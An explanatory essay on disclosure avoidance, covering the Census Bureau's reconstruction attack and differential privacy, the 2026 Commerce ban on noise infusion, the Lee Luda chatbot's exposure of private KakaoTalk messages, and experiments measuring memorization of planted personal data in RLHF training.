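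The right-hand column covers people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common answer in their block. They are also the only resident of their sex and age group, and their blocks have only one possible reconstruction. The attack matched 2.4 million of these 3.4 million people, and 2.3 million of those matches were correct, although swapping was supposed to protect exactly this group.

Abowd and colleagues ask whether the attacker could have learned the same thing if the person had never answered, a test that also helps with other small groups. Lincoln County in West Virginia is 96.7 per cent White, so anyone can guess that a resident is White whether or not she filled in the form, and the Bureau doesn't count this as a breach. But if the only Asian resident of a block had not answered, no table would have shown an Asian resident there.

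Race is often visible to neighbours, and critics doubt that the attack can reveal anything more sensitive. Abowd and colleagues warn that similar methods could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an overcrowded flat. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical case study, replies that the block tables don't cross-tabulate family relationships with age, sex and race, so many different reconstructions would probably fit them. It also notes that the Bureau has never published a reconstruction that includes relationships. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for race and ethnicity. The same study calls the reconstruction little more than a table lookup for over 90 per cent of people, but that ease makes the attack more dangerous.

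### Differential privacy and the price of one person

Differential privacy builds the question about the missing person into a mathematical limit. Let x be a database and x′ the same database with one person's record changed. Let M be the procedure that turns a database into published figures, with some randomness in it. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the definition. For every set of possible outputs E,

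P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

If ε is 0, the output has the same probabilities whatever the person answered, so it is useless. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one answer as with another. A looser version adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

The limit also restricts how much a release can change a reader's beliefs. Suppose a deckhand thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the ferry pilot takes antidepressants, or odds of 1 to 4. After any release at ε = 0.5, the odds can be at most 1.65 to 4, or 29 per cent, even if the deckhand knows everyone else's answers.

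A publisher can meet the limit for a single count by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale b sets the curve's width, and because one person can change a count by at most 1, b = 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, b is 2. Adding the noise to the true count centres the curve on that count, so its height at 8 is 0.25 if the true count is 8 and 0.15 if it is 7. The ratio of these heights is 1.65, and it is no larger at any other published value.

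The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b, or about 2.8. That is 35 per cent of a count of 8 and 0.035 per cent of a count of 8,000. The noise is the same size for both counts because it has to hide one person, who adds 1 to either. About 95 per cent of the time, it changes a count by no more than six. If a school district has 8,000 children who speak Spanish at home, the published count might be 7,994 or 8,006, which makes no difference to the district's plans. If eight children speak a rarer language, the published count might be 2 or 14, and the district could decide not to hire a teacher or could plan for nearly twice as many pupils as it has.

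Each further release uses up some of the privacy budget. If an agency publishes ten such counts about the same people, the ε values add up to 5, and e⁵ is about 148. To keep the total at 0.5, the agency must give each count an ε of 0.05, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 28. Readers would then learn almost nothing about a group of eight from the ten figures.

Further calculation on the published figures, however, uses none of the privacy budget, so the limit on privacy loss holds whatever someone does with a noisy table. Developers who want the same guarantee for a chatbot therefore add noise during training, so that the guarantee covers every answer the finished model gives.

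The basic guarantee protects one person at a time. For a fact that 14 people share, the exponent becomes 14 × ε, which at ε = 0.5 raises the limit from 1.65 to about 1,100. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 can't hide that nearly everyone at a clinic with 14 patients has the inherited form of a disease. Under the Bureau's test, this is a statistical inference, like the one about Lincoln County. That classification is easier to accept for a county of 20,000 people than for a clinic where the inference exposes 14 families.

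### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau called its main method the TopDown Algorithm. A policy committee first set the total budget and divided it among the statistics. The Bureau also chose to publish some figures exactly, including the country's total population.

The algorithm then counted people by their characteristics at each level of geography, from the nation down to the block, and added noise to the counts. The noise came from a bell-shaped distribution of whole numbers, which gave more accurate counts than Laplace noise for the same protection.

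Noisy counts can be negative, and county counts may not add up to the state count. The algorithm therefore adjusted the national counts until they were plausible and consistent, then fitted the state counts to them, and so on down to the blocks. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes how the result at each level constrained the next. Finally, the algorithm created an artificial record for each resident, and the Bureau made its tables from these records.

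The Bureau measured its budget in ρ, which plays the role of ε for bell-shaped noise. For the redistricting file it set ρ at 2.63. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With the Bureau's usual δ of one in ten billion, ε is about 18. In principle, the published figures could raise an attacker's odds about 80-million-fold. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues warn that one pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture, and a real attacker would gain far less than this worst case. But the mathematical guarantee alone is weak at this setting. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study by outside researchers, calls the system's overall guarantees poorly understood.

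The better evidence comes from repeating the attack. Abowd, Adams and colleagues ran the 2010 answers through the 2020 system, rebuilt the records, and looked for the people who stand out in their block. The share of matches with the right race and ethnicity fell from 95 per cent to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's answers. Swapping 5 per cent of households left the share at 97 per cent, and swapping half of them left it at 78 per cent. The heavier swapping also made most statistics much less accurate than the 2020 system did. These results cover one kind of attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

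Accuracy was lowest in the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8 per cent of the artificial records agreed with a real one, compared with 77 per cent in those with a thousand or more.

### Less detail for smaller groups

The Bureau used a different algorithm for its tables on about 1,500 detailed ethnic groups and American Indian and Alaska Native tribes. The algorithm, described in *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025), produced more detailed tables for larger groups. Choosing a table by a group's true size would itself disclose information, because one extra member could move the group into a more detailed table. The algorithm therefore used a tenth of the privacy budget on a rough noisy count, chose the table by that count, and used the remaining nine tenths on the figures in the table.

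The cut-offs below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *What You Should Know About the Upcoming Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics* (2023).

| What the Bureau published | Nation or state | County, town, census tract or tribal area |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No minimum | Fewer than 22 people |
| Total only | 0–499 | 22–999 |
| Sex by 4 age groups | 500–999 | 1,000–4,999 |
| Sex by 9 age groups | 1,000–6,999 | 5,000–19,999 |
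| Sex by 23 age groups | 7,000 or more | 20,000 or more |
| Margin of error (95%) for each count | ±3 | ±11 |

The Census Bureau published only national and state totals for groups that had fewer than 50 members nationwide in 2010. A tribe of forty would get a national total that is usually within three of the true count, and no data on its members' ages or home counties.

The system combines all three of the statisticians' tools. Noise already protects the members, so the minimum of 22 has an unusual purpose, which is to stop the noise from making empty groups appear to have members. Most combinations of a tribe and a place are empty, and without a minimum many of them would have shown a few residents who don't exist. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023), the Bureau withheld 99.2 per cent of the totals for tribal areas, nearly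 all of them for groups with no members there.

The minimum also removes real groups. If eight members of a tribe live in a county, the noise would have to add at least 14 for their count to be published. That happens less than 1% of the time, and the published figure would then be 22 or more. Haney and colleagues point out that this biases the published counts of small groups upwards, because a count near the minimum is published only if the noise doesn't push it below.

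The detailed tables also used nearly four times as much of the privacy budget as the redistricting file. Measured in the same way, the shares that Haney and colleagues list add up to a ρ of about 9.9. That total is the worst case, for someone who reports eight races and so counts towards as many as nine groups at each level. The Bureau could have cut the margins of error by a third by considering only three races per person, but it kept all eight because the lower limit would have dropped some people from groups they had named.

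### Objections from small places and tribes

The adjustments made after the noise is added are one source of error that does not average out. When the algorithm raises a negative count to zero, it subtracts people from other categories to keep the total the same, so small counts tend to rise and large ones tend to fall.

Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested trial files that the Bureau made from 2010 data. They reported in 2021 that the system undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, which could bias voting districts. They also found that they could still predict people's race accurately.

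Abowd, Adams and colleagues reply that Kenny's team confused statistical inference with a breach of privacy, which is a fair answer on the prediction of race. On bias, they cite a Bureau study by Wright and Irimata that found the redistricting file fit for drawing districts and for Voting Rights Act cases. Errors partly cancel when a state combines hundreds of blocks into a district, but they cancel much less in a village of three blocks.

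Tribal governments objected that noise could distort the figures for small reservations, which they use to plan services and seek federal money. The Bureau responds that it now publishes more about small groups than it did in 2010, when a group needed at least 100 members to appear. It also consulted tribal leaders and replaced its combined tribal groupings with separate figures for each tribe. But the consultations it describes dealt with how tribal citizens identify themselves and how to code their answers, so they don't settle the complaint about accuracy.

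According to the Bureau, the published total for a detailed group in tribal areas was on average 5.4 people away from the true count. That is about 0.3 per cent for a tribe with 2,000 members on its reservation, and 18 per cent for one with 30. The error grows when a tribe adds up its members across many places, because each count has its own noise. Combining 25 counties raises the margin of error from ±11 to about ±55.

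Advancing Justice-AAJC (2024), an Asian American advocacy organization, called the lower minimums an improvement on 2010 but saw limitations in the method. Small groups may not get the same terms in 2030, because the Department of Commerce banned noise infusion in June 2026 and the Bureau's leaders interpret the ban as covering swapping too, according to The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026).

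## The 2026 United States order that replaced noise with aggregation

The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise in Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order took effect on 4 June 2026 and applies to all official statistics published from then on by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts.

### What the order requires

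The order, published on the Department of Commerce's website as *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), ranks the methods that the two agencies may use. Coarsening is the first choice for every product. Suppression is a last resort, used only when a law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The order prohibits noise infusion. The department's primary objective is to give the public "accurate and objective information", and it promises to balance accuracy with confidentiality in each product.

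The order leaves existing law in force, including the statute that makes census answers confidential. According to notes published by The Census Project, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said at a statistics conference in August that the statute still forbids publishing tables from which someone could rebuild records and identify people. The Bureau therefore has to prevent the attack it ran on its own 2010 tables, but can no longer use noise, the method it adopted for that purpose.

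Commerce defined noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset but named no techniques. North Carolina's Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that Commerce had left most decisions about implementation for later. Bureau officials have since read the ban as covering swapping and most uses of synthetic data (artificial records that resemble the real ones). They will still allow probabilistic rounding because, they say, it leaves the underlying records intact. This method would turn a count of 23 into 25 three times out of five and into 20 the other two times, so the result is right on average. But adding noise to a finished count also leaves the records intact, so the two methods are hard to distinguish on that basis.

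### Accuracy as the argument on both sides

Critics of the 2020 system had argued for years that noise distorts the figures used to allocate money and political representation. Republican officials in Alabama sued to keep it out of the data for voting districts, and Christopher Kenny's team and tribal governments raised the objections described earlier. A coarse figure avoids one problem they all raised, because it is true. If a county has 23 members of a tribe and the Bureau publishes "20 to 29", the range misleads nobody who relies on it, whereas a noisy count with the 2020 margin of ±11 could be 12 or 34.

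Officials at the August conference also said that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to the people who use them. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The argument about representation has two limits, according to the same story. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that allocate seats in Congress, and Alabama's case ended without stopping the use of the noisy data, which states across the country then used to draw their districts.

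Better support for the order comes from business statistics. BEA had researched noise and was about to adopt it when the Commerce Department issued the ban. It switched to aggregation and rounding, which it says allows it to publish more data (presumably more than if it withheld figures) while protecting the companies that answer its surveys.

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, replies that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than any other method that stopped the reconstruction attack, not because it was mathematically elegant. He argues that removing it can only worsen the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and he expects future releases to be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. He concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than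 those of 2010, but part of the anger arose because the errors were easier to see than the distortions swapping had caused in the 2010 tables.

In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"*, the Association of Public Data Users (2026) adds that rounding is often less accurate than the methods it replaces. The British comparison of the 10-5 rule with perturbation, described earlier, supports this. The association also objects that detailed data would remain available only through secure research centres, which rural communities can't easily reach or staff.

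Some of the statisticians at the August conference accepted that giving accuracy priority is a policy choice, but thought that technical experts should choose the method. The Data Foundation, a more neutral party, also distinguishes the policy choice from the choice of method in an explainer, and warns that a policy can demand more than any method can deliver. The order may do little harm to statistics on large populations. For small ones the critics have the better case, because accuracy in the order's sense applies only to the figures that agencies still publish, and a village whose figure is no longer published gains nothing from the accuracy of the others.

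### Effects up to December 2026

The order affected the American Community Survey first. This annual household survey covers subjects such as language, income and health insurance, and is the only source of local estimates for most of its topics, according to the Census Bureau's notice of the 2025 release. The one-year results normally come out in early September. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it had no release date for them because it was assessing the order and looking for methods that complied with it. In a letter a month later, The Census Project called the delay a direct result of the order.

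The Bureau released the results on 29 October, about seven weeks late. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that analysts in Connecticut compared a sample of tables containing small cells with the same tables from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had published less.

This is evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts, but only for large places. The one-year results cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables. They also don't show whether people are as well protected as before. The Bureau may have found a form of coarsening that loses little useful detail at this scale, or it may have accepted more disclosure risk. Officials said in August that the acceptable level of risk is, and always has been, a policy decision.

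Small counties depend on estimates that pool five years of answers. On 4 December 2026 the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing the next set in January 2027. That release will show only part of the order's effect, because four of its five years had the older protections. The 2029 set will be the first made entirely under the order.

The Association of Public Data Users points to Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants each. If the Bureau applied the 65,000-person minimum to them, it would have to merge at least 17 of these counties to publish one figure, so all 33 would form only one area. Nobody has proposed that minimum for the five-year data, and the association stresses that the details are unknown. It also expects less detail on age. A school district that plans classes from single years of age may get only five- or ten-year groups, which can't show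 how many children will start school next autumn.

The association expects tribal areas to suffer as well, though no census table on tribes has changed yet. The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 tables remain available. Officials told the conference that the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had no voting-age population counts, less detail on race, and block figures only in some areas. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

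Tribes that complained about noise may therefore like aggregation even less. A tribe with 30 members on its reservation had a rough total in 2020 and may have no separate total in 2030. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) quotes notes from the August conference, in which an unnamed official said that small populations are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance".

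Other products fare differently, as the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) and the conference notes explain.

| Statistics | What happens under the order |
|---|---|
| Most economic indicators | Little change, because they already relied on suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for an alternative to noise |
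| Job statistics from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues for now, because agreements with 12 states require it |
| 2030 census | Trial tables in mid-2027, then public comment |

### The proposals to drop census questions

Leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to stop asking people about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. On the 2020 form, people wrote the name of their tribe under the question on race, so dropping that question would probably end the count of tribes. Three writers who described the plans in a piece for The Census Project call the order a pretext.

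The order does not require any of this. It covers how the agencies protect the statistics they publish, not which questions they ask. The Bureau could comply by asking about tribe as before and publishing the answers only for large areas. Collecting the answers could still be worthwhile, because the Bureau could produce national and state figures and researchers could study the rest in secure centres.

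The two changes also differ in how easily a later government could undo them. A new administration could revoke the order and publish more detail from answers the Bureau already holds, but it could not recover answers to questions the Bureau never asked. The order caused the delay to the American Community Survey, but dropping the questions would be a separate decision.

### How merging hides a small group

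Suppose a county has 40 members of a tribe, of whom 12 are children. The Bureau merges them with other small groups into a category of 2,000 people, 300 of them children, and publishes only the merged figures. The tribe's own figure disappears. If n is the size of the tribe, N the size of the category and T the number of children in it, a reader who knows all three can say only that the number of children in the tribe lies between

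max(0, n − (N − T)) and min(n, T)

Here the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 40, so the published figures rule nothing out.

The protection weakens when nearly everyone in the category has the same trait. If 1,990 of the 2,000 people were citizens, at least 30 of the 40 members of the tribe would have to be citizens. The protection also fails if another table gives the same category without the tribe, because subtracting one table from the other reveals the tribe's figures.

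Merging creates errors of its own. A tribal school that applied the category's 15 per cent to a tribe of 40 would expect 6 children instead of the actual 12. Noise with a margin of ±11 would give a figure between 1 and 23, so neither method is much use for a tribe of this size. For a tribe of 400 with 120 children, the merged rate would suggest 60 children, while the noisy figure would still be within 11 of the truth. Unlike the error from noise, the error from merging grows with the size of the tribe. An agency can also publish the margin of error for its noise, but readers can't work out how far a merged rate is from the tribe's own without the figure the agency has hidden.

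How often this happens will depend on how small a group must be before the Bureau merges it with others. In August the Bureau was still working out its guidelines.

### Pooling a small group's feedback

A developer of a chat service might hope to protect small groups in the same way. It could add the chats of the forty patients with the rare disease to a general training set with those of a million other users, instead of training a separate model on the patients' feedback.

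Pooling the feedback works as aggregation if the developer reduces it to one number. Suppose 36 of the forty patients prefer long answers, as do 400,000 of the million other users. The pooled share is 40.002 per cent, and without the patients it would be 40 per cent. Nobody can learn the patients' preference from the pooled figure. The assistant won't learn it either, so it will keep giving them the shorter answers most people want.

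Training on text is different, because a language model learns a great many things at once instead of a single average. For each word, the training process favours probabilities that match the training data. For a word w that follows a passage c, the best-fitting probability is

P(w after c) = (number of times w follows c) / (number of times c appears)

If a thousand people wrote a passage, the best-fitting prediction of the next word is an average over those thousand people, much like a figure in a table. If only the ferry pilot ever wrote "I take the early crossing, so my consultant told me to", and she wrote it once, the best-fitting prediction gives a probability of 100 per cent to whatever word she typed next. A million more chats don't change this, because none of them contains the passage. Everyone who joins the category in the merged table increases N and dilutes the tribe's share,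 but new users in the training set dilute only the passages that they also wrote.

Training includes some averaging, which can make the two cases look more alike than they are. Developers usually process chats in batches, calculate how each chat would change the model, and apply the average. In a batch of a thousand, the pilot's chat has a thousandth of the weight. But most of the other chats contain nothing about ferries or her drug, so they do little to cancel the change hers makes, and the effect builds up if the developer goes through the data several times.

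Real models fit their data less closely than the formula implies. They have limited capacity, may train on each chat only once or a few times, and predict rare passages partly from similar ones. Pooling therefore makes a model less likely to learn any particular record, although audits have found that models trained on very large datasets still memorized some rare records.

Pooling protects membership, because evidence that someone's chats are in a general training set shows only that she used a chatbot, not that she is a patient.

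The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *This ACS Awareness Month, the ACS Needs Defending*, compares the methods for protecting tables to ways of altering a class photo. Noise pixelates the faces, coarsening pulls the camera back until only the class as a whole is visible, and suppression crops people out. Pooling chats is more like putting the photo into an album with a million others, which makes it harder to find but leaves the faces as sharp as before.

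A closer equivalent of coarsening would be to make each chat less specific before training, for example by changing "ferry pilot" to "shift worker" and a village to a region. The developer would have to do this to every revealing detail, and some of those details matter medically. Advice about a drug may depend on a patient's working hours or plans to become pregnant.

Without that step, the patients could face the drawbacks of aggregation and get little of its protection. Forty people's chats are too few to change how the assistant usually answers, but a deckhand who types in the right details might still get back part of what the pilot wrote.

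## Lee Luda, the Korean chatbot that repeated private messages

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, built a chatbot from the private messages of about 600,000 people, and the chatbot sent some of those messages to strangers. The company launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 under the name Lee Luda (also written Iruda) and presented it as a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it in its first weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it on 12 January 2021, after complaints about offensive remarks and private details in its replies.

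The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service, and it estimated how much affection the other person felt for them. Every chat therefore included messages from someone who may never have used the app.

### What the regulator and the court decided

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ruled on the case on 28 April 2021. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages, or roughly 15,700 per user, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also stored 100 million messages by women in their twenties as possible replies, and Lee Luda answered users with messages from this set.

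Scatter Lab and its critics disagree about how much the replies revealed. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, reported complaints that real names and bank account numbers had appeared in them. Chief executive Kim Jong-youn told Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". Kim presumably meant Latin letters, since the replies were in Korean. Such a filter removes phone numbers but leaves names and villages written in Korean. The PIPC also found that the company had not pseudonymized the stored replies, which would have meant altering them so that nobody could identify a person without extra information.

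Scatter Lab had exposed some messages before the launch. From October 2019 to January 2021 it kept its models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages included 22 names without surnames and 34 place names at the level of a district or neighbourhood, according to Park (2021), *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a lawyer's note on the decision. They also showed the writers' sex and whether they were talking to a friend or a lover. An acquaintance might recognise someone from a first name and a neighbourhood alone, though a stranger could do little with them.

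The company had treated logging in to the older apps as consent, because their privacy policies listed "new service development" among the uses of data. The PIPC said users could not have foreseen from those words that their conversations would be used for a chatbot that might reveal them to others. It found eight violations and imposed penalties totaling 103.3 million won (about $93,000), or roughly 170 won (15 US cents) per user.

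About 400 people filed a lawsuit in January 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in a class action. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that training the chatbot was scientific research, which would not have needed consent. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, puts the awards at 100,000 to 400,000 won for each affected user and reports that Scatter Lab appealed. If all 600,000 users had won the lowest award, the total would have been 60 billion won, about 580 times the regulator's penalty.

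### Selecting a stored sentence or writing a new one

*이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a technical survey from a laboratory at Hanyang University, describes how the first version of Lee Luda produced a reply. A language model trained on KakaoTalk chats turned the recent conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software used these numbers to search the stored messages for suitable replies. A second model scored the candidates, and the software sent the highest-scoring one.

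In an example from an earlier version, a user asks what to have for dinner. The closest stored question, "what's for dinner?", scores 0.9, so the software returns the reply stored with it, a suggestion of black-bean noodles that somebody once typed to a friend or partner.

Lee Luda repeated messages by design, so it would have sent private messages to strangers even if its models had memorized nothing. The case is therefore poor evidence about memorization in model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Evidence about memorization has to come from experiments on models that write their own text.

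Scatter Lab later built such a model, Lee Luda 2.0, which generates each reply word by word. The table compares it with the first version. The sizes and context lengths come from Yoon, and the last three rows follow from how the two systems work.

| | First Lee Luda | Lee Luda 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How it replies | Selects a stored message | Writes a new one |
| Size of the reply model | 130 million parameters | 2.3 billion parameters |
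| Conversation it takes into account | 15 turns | 30 turns |
| A name in a reply | Somebody typed it | The model may have invented it |
| Checking replies before launch | Possible, since the store is a finite list | Possible only for a sample |
| Deleting one person's messages | Removes them from all future replies | Leaves the trained model unchanged |

The first version was riskier in one respect for the people in the data, because nobody could dismiss its replies as invented. But the store also gave Scatter Lab a complete list of possible outputs, which developers of generative models lack. The company could have inspected or filtered the messages one by one, as a statistical agency does with the cells of a table. Yoon counts this control as an advantage of selecting stored replies, and notes the drawback that everything depends on the quality of the store.

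While rebuilding the chatbot, Kim promised that it would say only "completely new sentences" that were not in the database. For example, if the training data contained "I'm still doing this", the new version would say "I'm working hard". This rule stops people from recognizing their own wording, but it protects facts less well. Suppose the database contained the pilot's message "My consultant says I have to stop the tablets before we try for a baby". A model could write "My doctor wants me off the medicine before I get pregnant", which is a new sentence that reveals the same secret.

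### A pool of 600,000 and a conversation between two

Lee Luda's pool of contributors was 15,000 times as large as the group of forty patients in the earlier examples. It would pass any minimum count that a statistical agency uses, but its size did not protect distinctive messages. If a woman once wrote to her boyfriend about a quarrel at his sister's wedding, only the two of them had that conversation, and either could recognize the message if the chatbot repeated it.

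The couple would learn nothing new from its content, but if the boyfriend hadn't submitted their chat to an app that rates affection, he could discover that his girlfriend had. This is a membership disclosure within a group of two. A friend who had been at the wedding could learn more, because the friend would have response knowledge and wouldn't already know what the couple had said about it.

This was unlikely to happen to any one couple. If each of the 750,000 users received 20 replies, the chatbot showed at most 15 million of the 100 million stored messages, and mostly to people who knew neither writer. Users made it more likely by posting screenshots of replies where anyone could read them. According to Choi, users of Science of Love protested that their chats seemed to have leaked, but it is unknown how many of them had recognized a particular message.

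Scatter Lab could have disclosed far less by keeping only messages that people had typed in at least ten separate conversations. This rule would have removed the message about the wedding and nearly all phone numbers and addresses, without any filter to recognize them. A minimum size for the whole pool would have changed nothing. Counting repeated messages works badly for long feedback chats, in which hardly any sentence occurs twice, but KakaoTalk messages are short. A sample chat in Yoon's survey consists of lines such as "tteokbokki?" (a dish of rice cakes) and "don't be late", which thousands of people have probably sent.

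For a minimum-use rule to work, the company would have had to count the conversations a phrase appeared in, instead of messages or people. A couple may send each other a private joke three hundred times, which would pass a minimum number of messages, and because both of them type it, it would also pass a minimum of two people. The US Census Bureau's rule of three people from three households guards against the same problem. Scatter Lab would also have needed to count before it removed duplicates from the store to improve its quality, because afterward each phrase appeared once, whether thousands of people had used it or only one.

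Such a rule would have made the chatbot duller, especially for people who write in a regional dialect or about a rare disease. It would also protect people less in Lee Luda 2.0, which takes up to 30 turns into account. The messages "Did the result come?", "Yes, it's positive" and "Don't tell your mother" are each common enough to pass, but the sequence may be unique to one family, and a model that trains on whole conversations trains on that sequence. The first version's store held separate sentences, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. This gave people some protection because a reply came without the rest of its conversation.

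### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In January 2021 Scatter Lab promised to discard both the store and the model. It also argued, as Asia Economy reported, that the model posed no risk because it had learned only patterns of conversation and held data as "vector values", meaning lists of numbers. The argument is wrong about the store, which held the sentences themselves. Whether it is right about the model has large legal consequences, because data protection law covers information about identifiable people. If a model contains none, its owner can copy, sell and keep it without answering deletion requests.

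Korean law lets companies use some data without claiming that it is anonymous. According to IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, they may use pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public-interest records. The Seoul court decided that Scatter Lab had not met the conditions. Because no filter catches every personal detail in free text, Park proposes excusing companies that miss some without intent or gross negligence. That would be fair to a careful developer, but it would not help the person whose details the developer missed. In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), creates a legal basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest. The amendment does not settle whether the resulting model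 is anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed that question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board did not accept that a model is anonymous merely because it consists of numbers, since those numbers can still carry information from the training data. Regulators must judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

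1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both judgments must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including the cost and time of an attack and any additional information a particular person might have. This additional information matters most for small groups, because a test that considers only strangers, and not the pilot's deckhand, would miss the most likely source of harm. The Board expects developers to document how they chose and cleaned the data, how they trained the model and how it withstood known attacks, including membership inference.

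If a developer passes, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the model's operation, and even unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. The regulation still covers the training itself and any personal data that users type in.

France's regulator, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how developers should carry out and document this analysis. It also recommends robust filters around a model to prevent the release of personal data. Filters suit a company that runs its own chat service, but a downloaded model does not include them, and Scatter Lab's models could be downloaded for 15 months.

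Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a view closer to Scatter Lab's in a discussion paper of July 2024. The authority argued that a language model holds fragments of words and the statistical links between them, and no personal data as such. A personal detail in an answer may be a coincidence, it said, and attacks that recover training text can take too much effort to count as reasonably likely. On this view, memorization is too rare to justify applying all of data protection law to a model, and regulators should concentrate on the training data and on a chat service's output, where a person can find an error or a leak and have it corrected. Deleting one person's data from a trained model may mean training it again, which is hard to justify if the model would almost certainly never have mentioned them.

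The strength of this argument depends on what "rare" refers to. A model that could reproduce only one in a million of Scatter Lab's 9.4 billion training messages could still reproduce 9,400 of them. The rate for the whole dataset also shows little about any one contributor, because the risk is concentrated in unusual messages. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer who reports a single average could call a model anonymous even if the pilot's chat is among the few it reproduces. To rule that out, the developer would have to test the most unusual records separately, including those from groups as small as the forty patients.

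## Experiments on memorization in preference training

The first Lee Luda sent out stored messages, so the case isn't evidence of how much a model memorizes when it learns from people's preferences. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) measured this at each stage of training in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means the sequence of fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, studied code completion, in which a programmer accepts a suggested line with one keystroke or ignores it by typing on. Their main test model was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone.

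### Planted secrets and a control model

To get text that no model could have seen before, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini Ultra, write 6,554 short Python programs for an encryption library that doesn't exist. Of these, 2,992 open a file. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that look like personal data, such as a medical records path ending in a man's full name, and labelled the altered programs as preferred. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs. The other 1,503 kept their original paths and got a negative label, so that a reward model would learn to favour personal-looking paths and push the main model towards them.

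The remaining 3,562 programs contained no personal data. From each one the researchers took a random line and labelled it as the preferred completion.

The researchers tested a trained model by giving it the code around the missing text and letting it write the most probable completion. They counted the completion as a match if the number of edits needed to turn it into the original, divided by the length of the longer text, was at most 0.1.

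A match alone doesn't prove memorization, because any competent model will close an open bracket. The team therefore used a counterfactual definition. Let f₁ be a model trained on a dataset that includes example x, f₂ a control model trained on the same data without x, and d the edit distance from the original. The model has memorized x if

d(f₁) ≤ 0.1 and d(f₂) > 0.1

If the assistant repeats the advice that the ferry pilot got from her consultant, it may have learned it from a medical textbook. If a model trained without her chat gives the same answer, her chat isn't the source. The Census Bureau's researchers applied a similar test to their reconstruction attack.

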